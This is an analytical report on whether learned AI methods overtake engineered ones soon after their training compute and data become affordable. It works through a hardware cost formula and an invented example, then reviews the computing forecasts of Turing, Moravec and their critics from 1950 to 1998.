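# Do learned methods win soon after their compute and data become affordable?

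## How to tell when a learned method became affordable

For most of the history of artificial intelligence, programs that could read handwriting or play strong chess relied on knowledge that people had written into them. Programmers decided which strokes separate a 4 from a 9, or how many points a bishop is worth. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies a general procedure with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the procedure tunes them on examples until the answers come out right. Since the late 1980s, learned systems have overtaken hand-coded ones in handwriting recognition, image recognition, translation, Go and many other fields.

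One explanation of the timing is that the ideas had existed for years, and learned methods won once a research group could pay for the computing power and get the data. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) makes the hardware half of this argument. Hooker dates backpropagation, the calculation that works out which way to adjust each parameter, to 1963, and by 1989 researchers had applied it to convolutional networks, a design suited to images. Deep neural networks still took about three decades to win wide acceptance, which Hooker attributes largely to computers that were bad at the arithmetic such networks need. The best-known case is AlexNet, a network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, its design differed little from networks of the 1990s except in size. On the data half,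 Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* suggests that the availability of good datasets may have determined the pace of progress more than new algorithms did.

The same reasoning can be used to make predictions. Hans Moravec, its best-known forecaster, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware. If that is right, hardware prices and dataset releases, which are largely public, should predict roughly when learned methods start to win in each field. To check this, we need the date when each win became affordable, which depends on a few definitions and one formula.

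### The terms

An *engineered method* gets most of its knowledge of the task from the people who designed it. An image recogniser that measures edges and textures by hand-designed rules, and learns only how to weigh those measurements, still counts as engineered. A *learned method* gets most of its knowledge of the task by adjusting its parameters on data or on its own play. The *crossover* is the point at which a learned method beats the best engineered method on the field's accepted test, such as a public benchmark or a match between programs. It doesn't depend on human performance, and can come long before or long after a machine matches people at the task.

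*Training compute* is the total number of FLOP in a system's final training run. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the rate per second. Training compute excludes the *search cost*, which covers the experiments that led to the final run, including failed ones, because researchers seldom publish it, as Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) points out. Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps records of AI training runs and hardware prices. *Price-performance* is computing speed per dollar of hardware, in FLOP/s per dollar.

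The *affordability date* is the first year hardware on sale could complete the winning run within a stated budget and in the time its makers allowed. The *data date* is the year a dataset large enough for that run became available to researchers. A program that learns a game purely by playing itself makes its own data, so only the affordability date matters. The *lag* is the number of years from the later of these two dates to the crossover, since a group needs both the hardware and the data to begin.

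### The cost formula

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a simple way to recover the size of a run from the hardware behind it: multiply the training time by the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak speed the run achieved. Turning the product around, and pricing the chips by the speed they offer per dollar, gives the cost of the hardware:

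**hardware cost = C / (p × u × T)**

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, p is the peak FLOP/s per dollar, u is the share of peak speed achieved (the utilization), and T is the training time in seconds.

When a paper doesn't state C, a reader can often calculate it. In a typical neural network, working out how to adjust the parameters after an example takes about twice as many operations as processing the example, so training on an example takes about three times as many operations as just processing it. If a network needs 3.3 billion FLOP to process one image and trains on a million images a hundred times each, training takes about 3.3 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^8, or 10^18, FLOP.

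The value of p comes from price lists. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) follows the common convention of measuring speed at 32-bit precision (about seven decimal digits) and prices in constant dollars. Most neural networks now train on GPUs (graphics processing units) or similar chips. Across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. For the models that machine-learning researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, although the sample was small and the difference could be chance. Spending on AI chips since 2023 has brought faster gains, with a doubling every 1.7 years, but Epoch AI found that these gains were uneven. Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers shifted to a new generation of chips. A smooth trend line can therefore be off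 by a year or two for any particular purchase.

The least certain number is u. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so they never reach the speed on the specification sheet. Epoch AI suggests 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks, and it measured values from 0.3 to 0.75 in its own tests on single GPUs. For its 2022 dataset of historical systems, it often assumed 0.1.

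The training time T matters as much as any of the other quantities. A run ten times as long needs a tenth of the hardware, so almost anything is affordable if the run can last long enough. The affordability date therefore uses the training time that the winning system's makers allowed themselves.

### An invented example

Suppose a learned method overtakes the engineered ones in 2020, after a final run of 10^18 FLOP that took ten days. Ten days are 864,000 seconds, so the hardware had to sustain about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Suppose also that chips on sale in 2020 offered 2.5 × 10^9 peak FLOP/s per dollar and that the run achieved 40% of peak. Each dollar then bought 10^9 achieved FLOP/s, and the hardware cost about $1,160.

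If prices halve every two years, the same run would have cost 2^5 = 32 times as much ten years before the win, about $37,000. It would have fit a $10,000 budget about six years before the win.

| Year | Hardware for the same ten-day run | Within $10,000? | Within $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $9.5 million | no | yes |
| 2000 | $1.2 million | no | yes |
| 2010 | $37,000 | no | yes |
| 2014 | $9,300 | yes | yes |
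| 2020 | $1,160 | yes | yes |

On a $10,000 budget, the compute became affordable in 2014. If a suitable dataset first appeared in 2018, the lag before the method won in 2020 is two years, which fits the claim that learned methods win soon after they become affordable. If the dataset had been public since 2005, the lag is six years and needs an explanation.

If the true cost is f times the estimate, the affordability date moves later by h × log₂(f) years, where h is the number of years prices take to halve. A utilization of 0.1 instead of 0.4 makes the hardware four times as expensive and moves the date by four years, from 2014 to 2018. The chip price also leaves out the server and the network. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) multiply the chip price by about 1.64 to get the price of a full server, and by another 1.23 to include the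 network that links servers in a cluster. Together these roughly double the cost and add another two years. The two corrections move the date to 2020, which eliminates the six-year lag.

The compute used to search for a design has the same effect. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a large language model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Small groups looking for a design that worked at all may well have repeated a low-compute run many more times than that. If a group owns its hardware, failed runs mostly add time. At a factor of four, the ten days in the example become forty on the same cards.

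A single lag of three or four years is weak evidence because it could come from errors in estimating when the method became affordable, but a lag of fifteen years is hard to explain that way.

### Whose budget?

When a method became affordable depends on who was paying for it. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the largest machine that any AI researcher could use. Moravec answered with a toy model in which the cost of computing halves every year. In it, 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with $10 million a year of computing each have enough power in year 14. Concentrating the money made enough computing power available six years earlier, though Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error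 in that time.

This report judges affordability against two round numbers, a *laboratory budget* of about $10,000 of hardware and a *company budget* of about $10 million. Neither measures what any particular group had, but the laboratory budget is roughly right for a university project. In a survey from April 2024, *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) found that the typical academic researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. Four gaming cards fit within the laboratory budget. Four of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would cost more than ten times that budget, at the $28,000 each that Epoch AI uses for 2024. Some firms have spent far more than the company budget. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, cost $800 million to acquire.

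They also put the cost of GPT-4's training run at only $40 million, counting just the value the hardware lost during the run. Both figures are correct, but the purchase price is the better measure of affordability because a group must find that money before it can start. Renting would lower the barrier, and a small laboratory could in principle rent a large cluster for a week, but 85% of the academics in the 2024 survey had no money for rented computing.

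The company budget is a thousand times the laboratory budget. The price has to halve about ten times to make up that difference, which takes twenty years at the rate in the example, so a company could afford the invented run in 1994 and a laboratory only in 2014. The choice of budget moves the date more than any other choice in the calculation.

### Falling prices and rising budgets

A training run can become affordable because hardware gets cheaper or because someone decides to spend more on it, and a price chart shows only the first.

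In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and found that it doubled about every 21 months before 2010. This is close to Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and is what one would expect if researchers spent steady sums on better machines. After 2010 training compute doubled about every six months, much faster than chips were improving. Then, from late 2015, large firms began training models with 10 to 100 times the compute of the existing trend, presumably because they had larger budgets.

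Epoch AI has since broken down the growth in compute used by the largest training runs. Each year the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for only about a quarter of the total growth. The rest came from decisions to buy more chips and run them longer.

The two budgets therefore define a window, from the company date, before which almost nobody could have done the winning run, to the laboratory date, after which thousands of groups could have. Any firm that cared enough could have done it in between, but we can't predict from chip prices in which year one will. Even with a perfect price chart, a forecaster could get the window right and still miss the crossover by a decade.

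### What would count for the claim, and against it

Short lags across many different fields would support the claim, particularly if no crossover came before its threshold. A lag is short if it is no longer than the error in the dates, which is a few years. One short lag is weak evidence, since any pair of trends will cross somewhere.

The condition about early wins can fail only if the budget is chosen in advance. No group can win with a run it couldn't afford, so if the budget were whatever the winner spent, the condition would always hold. If the crossover comes after the company date but before the laboratory date, someone paid to win early. A crossover before the company date would mean that $10 million was too low a ceiling and that the win could not have been predicted from the price chart.

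Long lags count against the claim, because they show that something other than compute and data was missing. The missing thing may often have been an idea. The affordability date is calculated by pricing the winning run on older hardware, even though researchers didn't yet know the winning recipe. Better recipes raise *algorithmic efficiency*, which means they reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In image classification, Epoch AI found that better algorithms contributed the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. If that rate applied to the invented example, matching the 2020 result with 2014 methods would have taken 2^8 = 256 times the compute, raising the 2014 cost from $9,300 to about $2.4 million. The six-year lag would then be the time it took to invent a cheaper method. That would explain the date without supporting the claim that the ideas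 already existed and only the hardware was missing.

Missing tools can have the same effect. Hooker observes that researchers had no programming language well suited to neural networks until Matlab in 1992. She also concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

The claim would be least useful for forecasting if the lag between a method becoming affordable and winning varied widely. A steady lag of eight years in every field would weaken the explanation, but a forecaster could still add eight years to the date a method became affordable. If lags ranged from one year to twenty, no single adjustment would give reliable forecasts.

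Any list of crossovers is also biased, because it contains only fields where the learned method won. If compute and data have been affordable in some field for fifteen years and engineered methods still lead, that field has a lag of at least fifteen years.

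## 1950 to 1998: forecasting machine intelligence from the price of computing

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the earliest well-known forecast to attach a hardware figure to machine intelligence. The figure was for memory, and the forecast did not mention price. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which, while the machine pretends to be human. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with about 10^9 bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes of questions.

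Turing's figure of a billion bits (125 megabytes) was a judgement. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He favoured the low end, and supposed that most of the brain's storage held visual impressions, which a machine playing the imitation game by typed message could do without. The Manchester computer he was using held about 165,000 bits, but he thought 10^7 was practicable with the techniques of 1950, so reaching a billion required only a hundredfold improvement. He saw no need for faster machines, since the parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerves.

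That left programming, which Turing considered the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. That comes to 1.1 billion digits if all sixty work every day of the year and discard nothing. To speed this up, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it, which would replace an engineered method with a learned one. He had already tried to teach a small machine by reward and punishment, with little success. He saw that this would be slow because a pupil with no other source of information can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. On his account, teaching limited progress more than computing speed did.

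### A million times too slow

In the 1970s, Hans Moravec was a student at Stanford, writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each frame. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) blamed AI's disappointing progress on computers that were about a million times too weak. In a revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he put the gap at a factor of 100,000 to a million.

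He derived the gap in two ways. Both started from the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which had cost about half a million dollars when new.

Moravec based one estimate on human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges, so he supposed that it applies a thousand operations to each image. The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second, each over a million points. A PDP-10 running carefully written code took 160 seconds to do one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. He then divided this gap by about 16, to 100,000, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

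He based the other derivation on counting states. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its compute power is log₂(N)/t bits per second. A PDP-10 could execute one of 2^5 instructions on one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations each microsecond, which gives 27 million bits a second. Moravec cut this to 8.5 million, mainly because different sequences of instructions often end in the same state. He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which can fire or stay silent every millisecond, which gives 4 × 10^13 bits a second. That is 4.7 million times the PDP-10's figure, a ratio he described as about a million.

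Moravec dated human equivalence by projecting the price of computing. The price of an electronic switch had fallen tenfold every five years, counting gains in speed and reliability. He expected it to fall faster for a while, because microprocessors were about to go into cars and washing machines as transistors had gone into radios. He forecast a hundredfold drop over the next five years and the usual tenfold drop over the five after that. About $1,000 then bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so the million of them needed for human equivalence would have cost a billion dollars. He therefore expected them to cost a million dollars in ten years, and he thought the same power would be in the price range of a pocket calculator fifteen years later. The ten-year forecast depended on the boom he expected, since a thousandfold fall takes fifteen years at the usual rate.

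The forecast also relied on software keeping pace with hardware, and Moravec defended this assumption with an analogy to flight. He argued that nobody could fly without a strong enough engine, however good the wings, but that with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers refined their wings after they had flown some bad aeroplanes, and researchers with fast computers could likewise try clumsy methods and improve the ones that worked. Some researchers still come to agree with Moravec. New Savanna (2026) quotes a computer-vision researcher who spent months designing networks by hand, then saw a simple system with far more training compute beat them in early 2021. The researcher then traced the view that compute comes first back to Moravec's 1976 essay.

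### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that the computers of the time, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

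Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and needed only faster machines. McCarthy called this "simply false" and replied with a calculation from Moravec's own figures. One image needs a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, which is 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, on a PDP-10. The newer KL-10 model would take 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he had a brute-force solution to vision that lacked only speed, McCarthy argued, he could run it overnight on one picture and show people the result.

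The same objection applies to any method that is supposedly waiting for hardware. Moravec's essay contains part of an answer. He often had to process tens of images to find out whether a change to his program had helped, and at nine hours an image, each comparison would take a week or more. A slow machine can demonstrate a known method, but it is poorly suited to finding a new one, which may take hundreds of comparisons. On this reading, the main obstacle was the time needed to search for a method. That supports the case for faster machines, but it also means McCarthy was right that the solutions weren't known yet.

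McCarthy held to his view for decades. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier, the ones Moravec had complained about, were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reported that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, so nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec remembered him joking that the missing breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

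Moravec's own answer, in Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, separated reasoning from perception. Eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, and a program must weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to interpret even snippets of it. He could see how existing hardware might suffice for reasoning, but found the idea "preposterous for sensing".

### From the retina to the brain

By the mid-1980s Moravec had given up hope of a government crash programme for AI, and he redid the calculation for his book *Mind Children* (1988), raising the requirement to 10^13 operations per second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would have that power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. That implies a ten-thousandfold fall in price over twenty years, or a halving every eighteen months. According to the book's description on LibraryThing,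 he expected machines equivalent to humans within forty years, which would be 2028. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec estimated that it would take one Cray 2 supercomputer to do the work of a retina and ten thousand to do the work of a brain.

In his 1998 paper Moravec raised the figure again, to 10^14, and set out every step. He started with the retina because it is among the best understood pieces of nervous tissue, and because robot vision programs do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, so each image involves a million detections. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to make one comparable detection. The retina processes about ten images a second:

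**10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS**

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

**1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 instructions per second**

The last step is the least precise. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 30,000 times larger. For the brain to be 100,000 times larger than the retina, the retina's area would have to be about a third of a square centimetre.

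The 1988 and 1998 estimates use the same figure for the retina and differ only in how they scale it up to the whole brain. Moravec explained in 2004 that he first scaled by the number of neurons and later switched to volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. His 1988 total implies that a brain is equivalent to 10,000 retinas, but the counts he gave in 1998, 10^8 neurons in the retina and 10^11 in the brain, imply only 1,000. With those counts, scaling by volume instead of neurons makes the estimate 100 times larger.

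Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, objected to comparing the retina and the brain by volume. The retina is a thin, highly optimised sheet and the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, so equal volumes of the two don't necessarily do equal work. Sandberg counted neurons instead, which made the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This must be a slip, because a smaller ratio gives 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure too large.

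Sandberg's second estimate is higher. He treated the cortex as about 10^8 columns of neurons, each linked to about 1% of the other columns, which makes 10^14 links. If every link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction to handle, the total is 10^16 instructions a second, or 10^10 MIPS.

Moravec defended scaling by volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons need the same materials and energy as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to get the most useful computation out of each unit of volume, however it divided that volume into cells. He admitted that the retina might be unusually dense in computation because it is important and thin, or less dense than usual because it has to be transparent. He also rejected counting switching events because the wiring makes a huge difference to how much useful work they do, although his own second derivation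 in 1976 had counted them.

He cross-checked this estimate using memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, and computers have usually had about one megabyte per MIPS. That gives 100 million MIPS again, but only if the ratio of memory to speed in the computers people buy also holds for brains.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated an upper limit on the brain's computing power. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get roughly 10^17 operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12. Bostrom expected the best machines to reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and his own limit between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether speed doubled every 12 or 18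 months. AI researchers might wait up to a decade longer to get access to such machines.

Estimates of the brain's computing power that differ by a factor of a thousand therefore give dates only ten to fifteen years apart, which makes hardware forecasts look more solid than the estimates behind them. Sandberg's two methods differ by up to a factor of ten thousand, but the dates they give are only 13 to 20 years apart.

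### Prices and dates

Moravec got the date in his 1998 paper by extending a chart of 150 computers built since 1900. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) put personal computers of 1997 at a little over 100 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a millionfold improvement, or twenty doublings. He estimated that computing power had doubled every two years until 1980, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. Twenty doublings from 1997 would end in 2017 if each took one year, in 2027 if each took eighteen months, and in 2037 if each took two years. Moravec chose the 2020s, and expected home computers to have this much power before 2030.

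He was forecasting when a computer costing about $1,000 would meet his requirement. Supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars were already within a factor of a hundred of it, and their successors would exceed it in a decade. But he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for less. His forecast therefore gives the date when machines become cheaper than people, well after a rich buyer could first afford one. On his price trend, a $10 million computer meets the requirement 13 to 20 years before a $1,000 one.

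| Forecast | Hardware required | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10^9 bits of storage | not given | about 2000 |
| Moravec, 1976–78 | a million PDP-10s, about 10^12 operations per second | $1 million | 1986 to 1988 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | $10 million | before 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | $1,000 | by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second | about $1,000 | 2020s |

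Two of Moravec's schedules from the 1990s leave around twenty years between cheap hardware and full machine intelligence. In the 1998 paper he compared human abilities to a landscape under a slowly rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory had gone under decades before, and the water had reached chess and theorem proving. Movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the high peaks, which would go under within another fifty years, or by about 2048, if the rate held. *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, from 1995, described four generations of robots lasting about a decade each. The first would come in 2000 to 2010 with 1,000 MIPS, and machines would surpass people in about fifty years.

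All these figures are for running a finished mind. Moravec gave none for training compute, although he foresaw that training would be done separately from use. He imagined large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, processing training data and then copying the results into every robot. If the robot ran at 10^14 instructions per second and the factory computer trained for a year, the run would take about 3 × 10^24 instructions. At the same price per MIPS, that computer would cost a million dollars in the 2020s. Moravec didn't make this calculation, and it depends on his factor of a thousand, which he qualified with "maybe".

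### Deep Blue as a yardstick

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Moravec used the match to test his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue had 256 special-purpose chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match that speed, one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best player ever, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to a task as strange as chess. On that assumption, the near-equal match supported his estimate.

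This is a weak test, because Moravec had no separate measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. Deep Blue would have had about a third of a brain's power under the 1988 estimate of 10^13, and about a thirty-thousandth under Bostrom's upper limit. Either ratio could be called plausible after the fact. The match fits Sandberg's lowest figure of 10^6 MIPS less well, since Kasparov would then have nearly held off a machine three times as powerful as his brain. But that could have happened if people play chess with cleverer methods than Deep Blue used.

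McCarthy believed that whenever a computer needs enormous amounts of computation to play a game as well as a person, its designers have failed to understand how the person does it. He expected that human-level chess programs would one day need far less computation than Deep Blue, so he would not have used a chess machine to estimate the brain's computing power.

Deep Blue is also poor evidence about learning because its methods were engineered. Its builders credited its play to speed, a large database of openings and endings, and scoring functions that they tuned with grandmasters.

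Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also commented on the paper, asked why the hardware had to be general-purpose. He guessed that one $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's evaluators. In that case, 256 of them, for less than $6,000, would give a desktop computer power comparable to Deep Blue's, and the hardware for human-level AI was already on sale. AI programs in 1998 typically ran on about 500 MIPS, so if Clemmensen was right, special chips would have multiplied that by 6,000, equal to more than twelve years of progress at Moravec's rate. Moravec replied that such advantages tended to be fleeting. For example, Motorola was leaving the modem business because ordinary processors could now do the job in software.

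### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but AI improved far less, which needs explaining if AI improves as fast as its hardware. Moravec argued that AI researchers never got the faster machines. As computers became cheaper, funding per project shrank at about the same rate, so the computing power behind a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, which he compared to an insect's brain.

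| Period | Typical AI machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a 1990s supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $0.5 million to $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

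The US government funded machine intelligence research generously in the 1950s and 1960s, first because it hoped for machine translation of Russian and then because it feared another surprise like Sputnik. Military funding fell at the end of the Vietnam war. Budgets recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then more research groups shared them and researchers liked having their own machines. Moravec attributed the lack of growth in computing power per program mainly to necessity, but also to habit and a lingering belief that the early computers should have been powerful enough. In 1990 the price of 1 MIPS fell to that of a cheap personal computer, so there was no reason for budgets to fall further. From then on the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove themselves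 across the country.

His best comparison is chess, which escaped the stall. Chess brought computer makers free advertising, so IBM, Control Data, Cray and others lent their largest machines or paid for special ones. Chess programs improved from a rating of about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of positions they could examine grew ten-millionfold. His second series comes from robot vision, where a computer with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one with 10 MIPS could track a complicated grey patch, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. He estimated that coarse three-dimensional awareness would need 1,000 MIPS. For finding objects in clutter, he estimated 10,000 MIPS, because programs running at 10 MIPS took about an hour to find them.

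The chess comparison is suggestive, but the sponsors provided engineers and years of effort along with the hardware, and Moravec credited a handful of good ideas as well as speed. The vision series comes from his own field and covers tasks that a robot must finish in a fraction of a second. A program that trains for weeks and then answers quickly does not need a fast machine in the same way. Moravec knew this because he had run learning programs on a few dozen workstations for weeks over the holidays.

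Even so, the stall matters for forecasting, because a forecaster in 1960 with a perfect price chart would have expected AI researchers to have 100,000 times more computing power by 1990, and almost none of that increase happened. A project that still had a million dollars in 1990, the price of a PDP-10, could have had about 1,000 MIPS by buying a thousand personal computers, if it could have made them work together.

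### Hanson's two questions

The economist Robin Hanson questioned both halves of this argument. He first asked whether progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the largest one available to anybody. If the median matters, a government could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If the largest matters, showing a stall between 1960 and 1990 requires evidence about the largest machines of that period, and Hanson thought some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

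In 1992 Moravec had tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on a version of that machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long passing messages to each other that he never got more than about 40 effective MIPS, the same as two of the 20-MIPS workstations on his desk. Other AI users had the same trouble, and the machines sat mostly idle. A more flexible successor cost at least a few million dollars, more than any AI project he knew of could pay. The real supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. So he answered that the largest machine in AI had little more usable computing power than the median one.

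Moravec accepted the case for concentrating resources, up to a point. He estimated that taking the computers from 99% of AI groups and giving them to the other 1% would multiply each remaining group's power by a hundred, equal to about seven years of progress. But he thought the political fallout would cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that each remaining group would still have ten times the power, so by Moravec's reasoning progress should still speed up. Moravec's seven-year estimate assumes that power doubles every year, as it did in the late 1990s. At the slower rates he gave for the stall, a hundredfold increase equals ten to thirteen years of progress, which strengthens the case for concentration.

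When Hanson asked how far he would take this claim, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given 100 teraops (10^14 operations per second) overnight. That is his own estimate of the computing power of the whole human brain. So he didn't believe that hardware as powerful as the brain would produce a human mind by itself, only that computing power determined the rate of progress under the conditions of 1998.

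Hanson's second question was about Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had improved with faster machines, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computing. These researchers worked instead on problems that seemed limited by knowledge, and they attributed their slow progress to the amount of knowledge people would have to write into the programs. If they were right, faster computers would help them little, and Moravec's examples showed only that computing had limited the fields he chose.

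Moravec replied that the pioneers who chose knowledge, among them McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had made "a giant mistake" in hoping to get intelligence from conscious thought alone. Most human skill is unconscious, he said, and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether the link between hardware and progress would hold for gathering those terabytes. Moravec never directly said yes. He expected that larger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet done, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

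Here Moravec came close to saying that AI needed data as well as computing, and a chart of computing prices leaves out data. His view was also most like Turing's here, though Turing had expected a teacher to supply the knowledge and Moravec expected a market to supply it.

### Four ways to spend $200 million a year

To make his intuition explicit, Moravec built the toy model in which 1,000 researchers reach human-level AI in year 20 and ten researchers could have enough computing by year 14. Besides the yearly halving of prices, it assumes that a researcher costs $100,000 a year and so does an ordinary workstation with its support. Workstations have 100 MIPS in year 1, and AI needs 10^8 MIPS. The first scenario, with a thousand researchers, costs $200 million a year. Ordinary workstations need about twenty doublings to reach 10^8 MIPS, which is where year 20 comes from. (Strictly it is year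 21, if the first machine has 100 MIPS in year 1.)

In the second scenario, the funder dismisses half of the researchers and spends their salaries on computers for the rest. Moravec gives each remaining researcher twice the computing and moves success up to year 19, but his doubling omits the saved salaries. The remaining 500 researchers cost $50 million a year, which leaves $150 million for machines. That is $300,000 per researcher, enough for three times the original computing.

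In general, if the funder keeps a fraction f of the researchers, each one accounts for $200,000/f of the budget. Take off the $100,000 salary, divide by the $100,000 price of a workstation, and the computing per researcher is:

**2/f − 1 times the original**

Moravec's figures correspond to 1/f. Spending the whole budget gives the results in the last two columns below, rounded to the nearest half year.

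| Researchers kept | Computing each, Moravec | Year of success, Moravec | Computing each, whole budget spent | Year of success, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 | 1× | 20 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 | 3× | 18.5 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 | 15× | 16 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 | 199× | 12.5 |

The error changes the forecast by only about a year, because the corrected figure for small groups is almost exactly double Moravec's and each doubling takes one year. The gap in the last row looks larger because he rounded 13.4 up to 14. Concentrating the money still makes the hardware available years earlier, but ordinary users don't benefit at first. An AI that costs $10 million a year in year 14 doesn't fall to the price of a workstation until about year 20, which is when the thousand researchers would have had theirs.

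The model leaves out research effort. A thousand people working for twenty years put in 20,000 person-years, while ten people working for fourteen years put in 140. Moravec had doubts about the group of ten because many advances depend on luck, and getting lucky depends on making enough attempts. But he thought the total amount of trial and error was manageable, because evolution had produced human intelligence in at most 10^18 survival experiments, including failures, and engineers had already repeated much of its work far faster.

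Hanson called this the start of a model. To finish it, Moravec would have to say how many trials AI needs, what each one costs, and how the number of successful trials depends on both the researchers and their machines. With that function and a forecast of hardware prices, one could work out the best research plan. Without it, the model can lead to strange conclusions. Hanson pointed out that if a crowd of researchers worked just as efficiently as a few, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

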